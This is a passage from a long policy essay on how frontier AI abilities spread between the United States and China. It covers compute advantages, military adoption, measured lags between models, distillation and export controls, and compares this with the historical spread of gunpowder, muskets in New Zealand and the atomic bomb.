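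These ratios matter even if both countries have the same model, because every running copy needs its own share of computing hardware. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares these copies to "virtual employees" doing a remote colleague's work. The United States could employ nine of them for every one in China, all equally able. The reviewer of Horowitz's book made the same point about rifles, which both the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army have.

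Efficiency gains don't necessarily close the gap. If a Chinese developer finds a way to run a model on a third of the hardware and publishes the method, American companies can use it too, and the ratio stays at nine to one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that cheaper methods help the poorer side catch up only if they help it much more than they help the richer side.

Parrack adds that the American advantage in running AI could be larger than its advantage in total compute, depending on how each country divides its compute. Suppose China has 1 unit and the United States has 9. If China spends half a unit on research and a single American laboratory matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times China's 0.5. If four American laboratories each matched China's research, the United States would have 7 units left, or 14 times as much as China.

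Compute also speeds up research, but less than proportionally, because many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. That is why Parrack's 3.5-fold edge in compute between leading laboratories makes American research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, doubling compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes research twice as fast.

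With a 1.9-fold difference, two laboratories that started level would be almost six months apart after a year if each relied only on its own research. Moonshot was able to match an Anthropic model in about two months, which suggests that either followers learn a good deal from leaders or the estimate is too high.

The same rule is a reason to be cautious about counting virtual employees. If their work also had diminishing returns, nine times as many would achieve only three times as much. For some tasks, extra copies hardly matter. A government that needs ten thousand copies to plan its supply convoys gains little from being able to run ninety thousand.

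National totals may also mislead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that progress depends on how much compute a single project can gather. By its estimate, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, barely 1 percent. If China put 10 of its 15 percent into one national project, that project could rival OpenAI. But only 5 percent would be left for the rest of the country, so China would have fewer AI workers in exchange for faster research.

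The American lead in compute might also shrink. In December 2025, the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, at a time when 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters mainly used chips of that generation. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, this would erode the advantage considerably, and China has more than twice America's capacity to generate electricity. So far, however, the American share of newly acquired compute has risen, reaching 78 percent in the first half of 2026 by Epoch's figures. Electricity could still become a tighter limit than chips if China learns to make enough good chips of its own.

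### Getting an army to use it

Chips can sit idle, or do work that nobody acts on. Danzig's image of a feast and a wired jaw described this problem, and others whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed agreed that adoption would be decisive. One said of officials and AI, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." The OpenAI researchers roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, and that in a single day these could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. They concede that nobody has yet turned output on that scale into a different kind of national power. Either the models were not good enough in February or, as with the first factory motors, people had not found the right way to use them.

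Organization can matter more than hardware. Suppose an army takes ten days to plan an operation, five for analysis and five waiting for approval. A rich army uses many AI copies to cut the analysis to half a day but keeps its approval process, so planning takes 5.5 days. A poorer army with fewer copies cuts the analysis to one day and also cuts approval to two days by letting junior commanders approve most plans, so planning takes three days. Even with ten times as many copies, the rich army would still be slower, because approval alone takes it five days.

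The poorer army has also taken a risk, since junior commanders may approve bad plans. Large forces change slowly partly because of this risk, and their caution is sometimes reasonable.

Companies face the same difficulty. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that because frontier models are now widely available, differences in results must come from how well firms can absorb the models. That claim is too strong, since firms also differ in how much compute they can pay for. But differences in this ability do explain why two firms that buy the same service can get very different returns.

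It is hard to say which large military will use AI better. The United States has long experience of combined operations, which should help it judge what AI can do in war, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. But Horowitz warns that being in the lead makes it hard for a military to argue for disruptive change, and he gives the Royal Navy as the example the United States should fear.

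### Why power might spread faster this time

The simplest reply comes from Horowitz's own theory. Computing costs make a military algorithm harder to create, but once written, the software spreads easily, whereas every additional aircraft carrier has to be bought. A targeting program that took one army years to develop can run on a second army's machines the day after an ally shares it or a spy steals it. The second army also gains some of the first's organizational learning, because the program embodies decisions about who needs which information and when.

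AI might also help its users reorganize. A capable model can write training courses, run staff through simulated crises, connect old databases and answer a supply clerk's questions at any hour, whereas the carrier *Liaoning* could not teach Chinese sailors how American crews move aircraft around a deck. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider whether AI could shorten the decades of training and funding that states have needed to build networks of allied militias. They find the mechanism plausible but the evidence thin, and they have less confidence in it than in any of their other claims about terrorism.

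This reply is strongest where the obstacle is ignorance, but many obstacles to adoption come from people protecting their status and careers. British admirals neglected carriers despite good advice, and a general who would lose his command in a reform will not welcome the plan even if a machine wrote it. A government that fears losing a war can overrule such people, so adoption may be slow in peacetime and very fast once fighting starts.

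Some of the sceptics have already been wrong about drones. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He argued that drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and that most countries lacked the communications to use them well. That was a reasonable description of large drones flown by satellite from another continent. But within a few years Ukraine and Russia were fighting with small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each, and Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024.

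Criminals also adopted drones quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. No cartel has a general staff or a large industrial base, but the cartels only needed a cheap product that civilians already bought. According to Horowitz's theory, products with that combination spread fastest.

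Practice mattered even with drones. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024, and its pilots and engineers constantly changed tactics as Russia learned to jam their drones. Kempkey and colleagues stress that people learn skills in conflict zones that no manual contains, and mention reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone flying. A small force can evidently acquire enough skill to hurt people in a year or two. Coordinating hundreds of thousands of drones with artillery and infantry along a front is a much larger task, closer to what the carrier navies had to learn.

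AI will probably spread faster in some uses than in others. A state that already has good hackers can give them a copied model within a month. Rebuilding an army's planning around AI may take years, and rebuilding an economy around it may take longer.

### Slower shifts, harder to see

If copying moves power slowly, a leader has less reason to attack to prevent it. In Bas and Coe's model, a leader whose chance of winning would fall from 70 to 50 percent attacks if copying is likely enough. But if the follower cannot yet run many copies or use them well, the leader's chance might fall only to 65 percent. That 5-point shift is smaller than the 10 points the two sides would together lose by fighting in that example, so the leader does not attack, however fast its rival copies. The balancing view is also weaker when copying moves power slowly, because a follower that has the model but little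 of the power can do little to balance the leader.

Slow adoption is also dangerous because foreign analysts can easily miss it. In 1941 the United States knew roughly how many carriers Japan had. But Japan gathered them into one fleet only eight months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and analysts could not have learned what that change made possible by counting ships. Horowitz expects innovations that require great upheaval to make conflict more likely, since they can shift power towards smaller and more flexible states. A leader with nine times its rival's compute may therefore worry little about a copied model and misjudge a rival that has spent several years learning to use it.

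## How fast and how completely frontier AI is copied

Estimates of how far followers trailed the leaders in 2026 range from one week to ten months. People use different tests and count from different dates. The choice matters because a leader that believes its rival is a week behind has more to worry about than one that believes its rival is ten months behind.

### Measuring a lag

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's scale, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released on December 1, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Ergo was therefore 175 days behind at release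 and 177 days behind on December 3. This put the best American open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

These figures describe only the past. On December 3 the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows how long open-weight models will take to match that score.

The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when the leaders are improving faster. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, if the leader can do a job that takes a person 16 hours, a follower two months behind can do an 11-hour job, and one eight months behind can do a 4-hour job.

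### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3.1 Pro looks much weaker on Epoch AI's index of general ability. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that Kimi scored 162, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed on April 23. Moonshot's customers got Kimi on October 23, so it was six months behind on this index, compared with 52 days on Raschka's scale. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

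The US government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In May, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek itself had chosen to report, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own set of tests in advance, so it could not pick those on which the Chinese model did badly. Some of its results were:

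| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing known software problems | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished | 44% | 78% |

CAISI combines such results with a method from school testing. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is

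1/(1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time. A test made of much easier tasks would hardly reveal the gap, because where DeepSeek's model succeeds 98 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.9 percent.

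Developers can also train their models on practice exercises that closely resemble a public test, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis notes. The firm's staff still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests the firm selected. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar mismatch. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2, its June model, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished programming test. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

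An analysis of 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, found the same pattern more widely in 2026. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. Some leading American developers have also had access to parts of the "private" tests. Still, the private tests are probably the better guide for a government that wants to know what a rival's model can do on an unfamiliar problem.

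Skills also spread at different speeds. Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, came out a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5, and it beat both in tests of building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a 6 to 12 month lead. But when the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a six to seven month gap in hacking ability, even for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

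The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Raschka counts from public release, but the leader has usually had the ability for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first gave only to selected users. If Fable 5's abilities already existed when Mythos Preview finished training, Ergo's lag at release grows from 175 days to about 289, minus however long Amazon held its own finished model.

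The most recent government results do not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest Chinese model. In early December, the newest Chinese model on NIST's published list of assessments was GLM-5.3, from August. (NIST is the parent agency of CAISI, which it now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Without an official test, the best guess is that Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on familiar tasks and perhaps six or more on unfamiliar ones.

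### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues think followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a new kind of model, and find that the time open models took to match an era's first leader roughly halved from each era to the next. In the era of reasoning models, it took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

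But the leaders have also sped up. The average interval between frontier releases fell from 120 days in the reasoning era to 51 days in the agentic era. While followers caught up, the leaders had time for about two releases in the reasoning era and almost three in the agentic era. A follower can therefore match a given model sooner than before and still be more releases behind when it does.

Other measures show the gap both narrowing and widening. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by an American think tank, uses Epoch's index to show the gap between the United States and China falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. It then grew to about 9 by November 2025, and a later comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Kimi K3 put it at 5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that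 the British institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Just Security reports that China has lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023.

Since 2024, China seems to have repeatedly closed most of its gap with the leader and then fallen back, although the trend in 2023 and 2024 alone would have led the leader to expect China to overtake it soon. This pattern gives the leader less reason for preventive war than steady progress toward equality would, but each new Chinese release may briefly look like the start of such progress.

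### The routes of copying

Followers often rediscover a method once they know it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which spent extra computing time reasoning before it answered. DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, 130 days later. DeepSeek had clues. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for work on game-playing AI, and by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing on the subject.

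American and Chinese developers learn methods from each other's published research. One example is quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Chan, a China specialist who testified to a House committee in April, described how Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on four-bit numbers. American laboratories and chipmakers are pursuing similar methods, but Chan thinks Chinese developers depend on them more because they have fewer chips.

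Open weights let a developer start from someone else's finished model. American firms use Chinese models this way too. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, AI researchers were still using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple, and some ran it on their employers' machines. By August, Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models including Kimi and DeepSeek's, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. Cloutier and colleagues note that this was twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Some of that traffic surely went to models from other countries, but American businesses now have their own reasons to want Chinese developers to keep publishing, and a ban would hurt them as well as Moonshot.

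Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Researchers who left Meta, for instance, helped start the French company Mistral. Such moves are ordinary and legal, but staff can also steal documents. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recounts.

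Stealing a model's weights would give the thief an exact copy, including skills that the owner's public service blocks, and would cut the lag for that model to zero on the day of the theft. But the American accusations of 2026 mostly concern collecting models' answers, which is a slower and less complete way to copy them.

Followers also need enough chips to turn a known method into a finished model, and export controls haven't fully kept chips out of China. RAND described how chips reached the country through the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC despite the controls, and developers can also smuggle chips or rent computers abroad.

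### How distillation works

Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller, cheaper model from a larger one. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry paper, calls the original model the teacher and the new one the student, and reserves "adversarial" for distillation without permission from the teacher's owner.

A developer usually starts by choosing the skills it wants and collecting questions that require them. The teacher model answers the questions, often including its reasoning or a full record of how it completed a task. The developer discards wrong or badly written answers, then trains the student model to produce the remaining ones. Finally, it tests the student and collects more examples where the student is still weak.

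Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. Later work aimed at more complicated skills. In a February 2026 paper written with the food-delivery company Meituan, researchers used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents on a programming problem.

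A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers pay for the answer to a hard question once and can then train on it as often as they like. Reuters found that distillation had spread from universities into industry and that Beijing encourages it, mainly to make AI cheaper for factories. The government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

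Armed forces could also benefit from copying frontier AI. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a project that collected eight answers to each question from an OpenAI model and corrected the weaker ones by hand. The paper also describes work linked to the Chinese military on hiding distillation from the owner of the model being copied.

The largest alleged campaigns are far bigger than these research projects. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. SCSP reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba's operators of more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. It also reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of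 the model's release. All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked them.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was just one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real progress and that test scores cannot separate that progress from gains through distillation.

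The alleged number of exchanges does not track success very well. Anthropic attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models on Raschka's scale. The comparison is rough because the counts cover different periods and leave out exchanges with other American models. A few good examples may also help more than many poor ones.

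Kimi K3's uneven skills are better evidence for distillation. The Decoder suggests they fit the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. A model can learn website design from another model's answers, but it will learn less about breaking into computers if the other model refuses to demonstrate it.

GLM-5.3, by contrast, is evidence that followers can reproduce some important skills without training on large numbers of the leading model's answers. In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated break-in tools from start to finish without help, and let only trusted defenders use it. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model had strong abilities of the same kind. The Anthropic researchers had an interest in stressing the danger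 of a rival's product, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai may have learned something from other American models, but it could hardly have relied on millions of answers from Mythos Preview, because so few people had access to it.

### What happened when companies tried to stop it

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic consider this use of their services a breach of contract, but a contract is hard to enforce against a customer who conceals their identity. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* describes a September government advisory about "transfer stations", resellers that offer cheap access to American models and conceal the real user. Many of their customers only want to use the models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a House committee found that Chinese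 users kept their access through such intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their controls.

Government action has had modest results so far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill against "model extraction attacks" in April, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but promised nothing specific.

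Blocking may nevertheless have begun to work by autumn. The clearest sign is that Z.ai missed its November release, which people familiar with the company partly blamed on better American defences. But a single delay could have other causes, and the new restrictions on chips arrived at about the same time.

### If the leader slowed down

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 1, 2026) argues that the gap between two developers is a poor guide to what would happen if the leader changed its pace. It divides Chinese AI abilities into those built from domestic computing power, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff, purchased training exercises and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. If the leader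 slows, the follower continues to make domestic progress but gradually runs out of things to copy.

A simple calculation, which is not theirs, makes the difference clear. Let the leader make one month's worth of progress each month. The follower makes *h* by its own work and also copies a fraction *k* of the remaining gap, *G*. The gap stays the same when both move equally fast, that is, when *h* + *kG* = 1, which gives

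*G* = (1 − *h*)/*k*.

Many combinations produce a steady four-month gap but lead to different futures. The table gives gaps in months of progress at the leader's original pace.

| Follower's own pace (*h*) | Share of the gap copied per month (*k*) | If the leader halves its pace | If the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | Gap settles at 1.5 months | Level after 8 months |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | Gap shrinks towards zero | Level after 5.5 months |
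| 0.8 | 5% | Follower takes the lead after 10 months | Level after 4.5 months |

A pause of one month would cut the gap from four months to about three in every row. This supports Abu Baker's argument in the LessWrong thread that American companies could pause for a month without risking their lead. Over a longer slowdown, the follower's own pace matters much more.

Nobody has measured that pace. Parrack's estimate that a leading American laboratory's extra compute makes its research 1.9 times as fast would put *h* at a little over 0.5. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, each of the two would do research at less than a third of Anthropic's pace. Both figures assume equally skilled researchers, and may be too low because Chinese developers are efficient.

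If *h* is between 0.3 and 0.6, Chinese developers could come close to a leader that keeps moving at full speed, but they could not pass it by copying. A follower that caught up would have nothing left to copy and would fall back to its own slower pace. American leaders who see the gap shrink from six months to two may therefore be wrong to expect the trend to continue until China is two months ahead. Chinese developers could still take the lead if China gained far more compute, or if one of them made a discovery that American companies could not quickly copy.

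### What the controls could change

Chip export controls mainly reduce the follower's own pace. If they lowered *h* from 0.5 to 0.4 while *k* stayed at 12.5 percent, the steady gap would grow from 4 months to 4.8. The controls also limit how many copies of a finished model a country can run, which may matter more. But Chan and Reuters both observe that a shortage of chips gives developers a stronger reason to distil. Tighter controls could therefore increase copying and lose some of their effect.

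Limits on distillation reduce *k*. If distillation accounted for half of all copying and American companies stopped it completely, the steady gap would double to eight months, though it would reach only about six months after a year. They would not stop it completely while resellers remain in business. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects the abilities of companies that depend on distillation to suffer as detection improves. The think tank paper *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, argues that companies cannot solve the problem alone and that the government should use limits on distillation to complement chip controls. Neither measure can stop followers from reading papers or rediscovering methods.

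Tilmanr and Schaeffer focus on distillation because its influence is plausibly large and much of it can be fixed, compared with the other routes. Checking customers' identities requires no new factories or treaties, but strict checks would annoy legitimate users and reduce American companies' sales.

Laboratory security does less than the other controls to widen the ordinary gap between a leader and its rivals, but it prevents a rival from catching up suddenly by stealing model weights. Such a theft could erase an eight-month lead overnight, and the leader might not find out until the rival used the model. The other controls would still limit how many copies the rival could run and how quickly it could build a successor.

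## Whether firearms and the atomic bomb brought war as they spread

The Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb in four years with the help of stolen designs, and the United States did not attack to prevent it. Muskets took about three decades to spread among the Māori tribes of New Zealand, and the first tribes to acquire them killed or enslaved thousands of their neighbours. The weapon that spread more slowly brought more war, so speed cannot be the whole explanation.

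Bas and Coe apply their model to both cases. In their model, a state with a monopoly attacks if the expected loss of power is large, likely and lasting enough to outweigh what it would lose by fighting. Gunpowder took centuries to spread from China to Europe, and its effect on war is harder to fit into the model.

### How gunpowder spread

According to a Reed College article, Chinese soldiers were experimenting with gunpowder weapons by the tenth century, while Europeans adopted them only in the 1300s. The Song dynasty, which faced strong enemies to the north, tried to keep China's advantage by banning sales of sulphur and saltpetre to foreigners in the 1060s and 1070s, much as Washington now restricts chip exports. The ban did not help for long. The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, captured the Song capital in 1127 along with its craftsmen and stores, and soon used gunpowder bombs. The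 Mongols later learned about gunpowder weapons from both the Chinese and the Jurchen.

By the late 1200s Chinese metalworkers were making true guns, metal tubes that fire a projectile. The first good evidence of guns in Europe comes from England and Florence in 1326. Mongol armies or Middle Eastern traders could plausibly have carried the knowledge across Asia, but no document shows how it travelled. Neighbours who were fighting each other copied guns much faster than distant societies with little contact.

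In *The Gunpowder Age*, the historian Tonio Andrade rejects the older view among historians that Confucian culture caused China's later weakness. Mirsky (2016), who reviewed the book, finds this convincing. Europeans pulled ahead in cannon in the late 1400s, but the Chinese adopted Portuguese guns in the early 1500s and Dutch ones later. Andrade calls the period that followed, until about 1700, an "Age of Parity." In 1662 a Chinese army took the main Dutch fort on Taiwan, and in the 1680s Qing troops forced the Russians out of a fort on the Amur River.

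China fell behind when it stopped fighting large wars. Jeremy Black's review of Andrade's book summarizes the explanation as the "Great Qing Peace of 1760 to 1839", during which Chinese armies got out of practice. Britain's guns and ships were far better when it attacked in 1839.

### Why Europeans kept improving their guns

Rulers in India and elsewhere also fought often, so war alone does not explain Europe's lead. Hoffman argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that western European rulers competed in an unusual winner-take-all tournament, which gave them reason to spend heavily on gunpowder weapons. Rulers elsewhere had much less reason to do so, given their political incentives and military conditions. China's most dangerous enemies, for instance, were often steppe horsemen, against whom early guns were of limited use.

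The earlier model of a contest between AI developers roughly describes this tournament if the contestants are rulers who must each pay a fixed cost to compete, such as the cost of setting up a tax system and a navy. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. Two equally efficient rulers each have an even chance of winning and spend 25 on the contest, so each expects a profit of 50 − 25 − 10 = 15. Now suppose one ruler gets three times as much military strength for the same money. The weaker ruler would have a 25 percent chance of winning and spend about 19, for an expected loss of about 4 after the fixed cost. The weaker ruler therefore stays out, and the stronger one has no reason to improve its guns.

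After Qing China destroyed the Zunghars, its last great rival on the steppe, in the 1750s, it was in much the same position as the stronger ruler. Japan was similar. Its warlords began copying Portuguese guns in 1543 and were using huge numbers of them within decades. But after a single government ended the civil wars, Japanese guns improved little for two centuries.

In Europe, rivals copied each other quickly. In 1494 the French king Charles VIII invaded Italy with mobile cannon that could smash medieval walls. Over the next few decades, Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls and angled bastions, and other rulers adopted both the cannon and the walls. Gunfounders and mercenaries also sold their skills across borders. Copying therefore helped even out power within Europe, in that no ruler conquered the continent. But small states that could not afford the new fortresses and armies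 lost ground. Because each copy pushed the leading powers to improve again, the gap between Europe and societies outside the contest widened. Hoffman counts colonialism and the slave trade among the consequences.

In Europe, war mostly drove the spread of firearms, rather than the other way around. Rulers who were already fighting over territory, religion and dynastic claims had reason to copy and improve guns. The European case therefore gives little support to the claim that the spread of a weapon causes war. It gives no more support to the claim that copying keeps the peace, since the leading states fought for centuries while power stayed fairly even among them.

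Bas and Coe would not expect the spread of firearms to cause many preventive wars, because most improvements in guns were modest and rulers could seldom foresee the next one or who would get it.

### Muskets in New Zealand

Māori tribes got muskets from European traders, and tribes near the best harbours got them first. Ngāpuhi, a group of related clans in the far north, got muskets early but at first gained little from them. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, the first muskets were unreliable and slow to reload. When Ngāpuhi first used muskets in battle, around 1807, they lost to the rival Ngāti Whātua tribe, who fought with traditional weapons.

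Ngāpuhi kept buying muskets. Their leader Hongi Hika encouraged missionaries to settle nearby because, according to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, he knew a mission would bring more trade. From 1818 Ngāpuhi war parties raided across the North Island. In 1821 Hongi returned from a trip to England and Sydney with about 300 muskets, and over the next few years he led large armies against tribes from Auckland to Rotorua. Ngāpuhi suffered heavy losses but crushed opponents who had retreated into fortified villages.

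Having more muskets than their rivals helped Ngāpuhi get still more. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* notes that a musket could cost 200 baskets of potatoes around 1820. At that price, 300 muskets would have cost 60,000 baskets, though Hongi got many of his by trading gifts he had received in England. Ngāpuhi put captives to work growing food and preparing flax to trade for more muskets, which helped them take more captives. Te Papa's *War, migration, and change* points out that they still depended on Europeans for gunpowder, lead and repairs.

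Other tribes therefore had strong reasons to arm. Te Rauparaha, a leader of the Ngāti Toa tribe, took his people south to the Kāpiti coast, where they could find land and more chances to buy muskets. From there they attacked tribes in the South Island.

By around 1830 almost all tribes had muskets, and uneasy truces followed. Defenders had rebuilt their fortifications to withstand musket fire, so attackers could no longer win easily. NZHistory's *End of the wars* adds that tribal economies could no longer sustain the fighting and that missionaries helped rivals make peace without losing face. Disease had also weakened everyone.

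This sequence partly supports both the war view and the balancing view. Uneven copying coincided with terrible wars, which faded once the copying was nearly complete. But the new balance did not protect people outside it. In 1835 two tribes from the North Island, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded the Chatham Islands and killed or enslaved many of the Moriori, who had a tradition of pacifism.

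Estimates of the deaths are rough. Watters, in *Musket Wars*, puts the number of Māori killed between 1818 and the early 1830s at 20,000. Te Ara's *Population changes, 1769–1840*, an encyclopedia entry by the demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai, suggests that warfare directly or indirectly caused perhaps 700 deaths a year from 1810 to 1840. That comes to 21,000, or about one in six Māori deaths in the period. Bas and Coe cite estimates that the wars reduced the population by more than a quarter. This looks too high, because Pool and Kukutai estimate that the population fell from about 100,000 in 1769 to between 70,000 and 90,000 in 1840, mainly from disease.

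### Did the muskets cause the wars?

Bas and Coe think the armed tribes attacked partly because they expected to lose their advantage soon. European ships were visiting more of the coast, and nobody could stop other tribes from trading with them. Fighting was also easier for the attackers because muskets let them kill from a distance and potatoes, another European import, could feed war parties on long journeys.

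In the model, even a small chance of copying leads the leader to attack when a weapon is this decisive. In the earlier example, a leader whose chance of winning would fall from 70 to 50 percent attacked if copying was more than 39 percent likely in each period. If a monopoly on muskets raised the leader's chance of winning to 90 percent and nothing else changed, the threshold would be about 6 percent.

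The historian Angela Ballara disputes that muskets caused these wars. NZHistory reports her view that the wars were about custom, were often fought to settle old scores, and would have happened without muskets, though less destructively. Hongi, for example, wanted to avenge an earlier defeat. Ballara and another historian, James Belich, also think that potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did.

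A tribe seeking revenge and a tribe protecting its monopoly would both have attacked while their enemies had few guns. To tell the two motives apart, historians would need evidence that leaders worried about their neighbours' future gun purchases, and Bas and Coe offer little. The case fits their conditions well, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that strong tribes attacked because they could win.

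Muskets also spread differently from open-weight AI models. They arrived ship by ship, so one tribe could be years ahead of another, whereas anyone can download open weights on the day of release. Bas and Coe recommend that powerful states that supply arms change their deliveries slowly and match what the recipient's rival gets from its own supplier, to avoid sudden shifts in the balance between recipients. An open release is sudden, which goes against the first part of this advice, but it follows the second almost perfectly because both sides can get the model at the same time. The chips needed to run the model spread much more like muskets, so one side can still get ahead.

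### How the Soviet Union copied the bomb

The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. Soviet physicists had been working on a bomb since 1943. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also gave the Soviets secrets. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American design.

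The Americans also published useful information in the official Smyth Report, which came out days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described in general terms how they had produced material for the bombs, from which others could learn which routes were worth trying. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium themselves.

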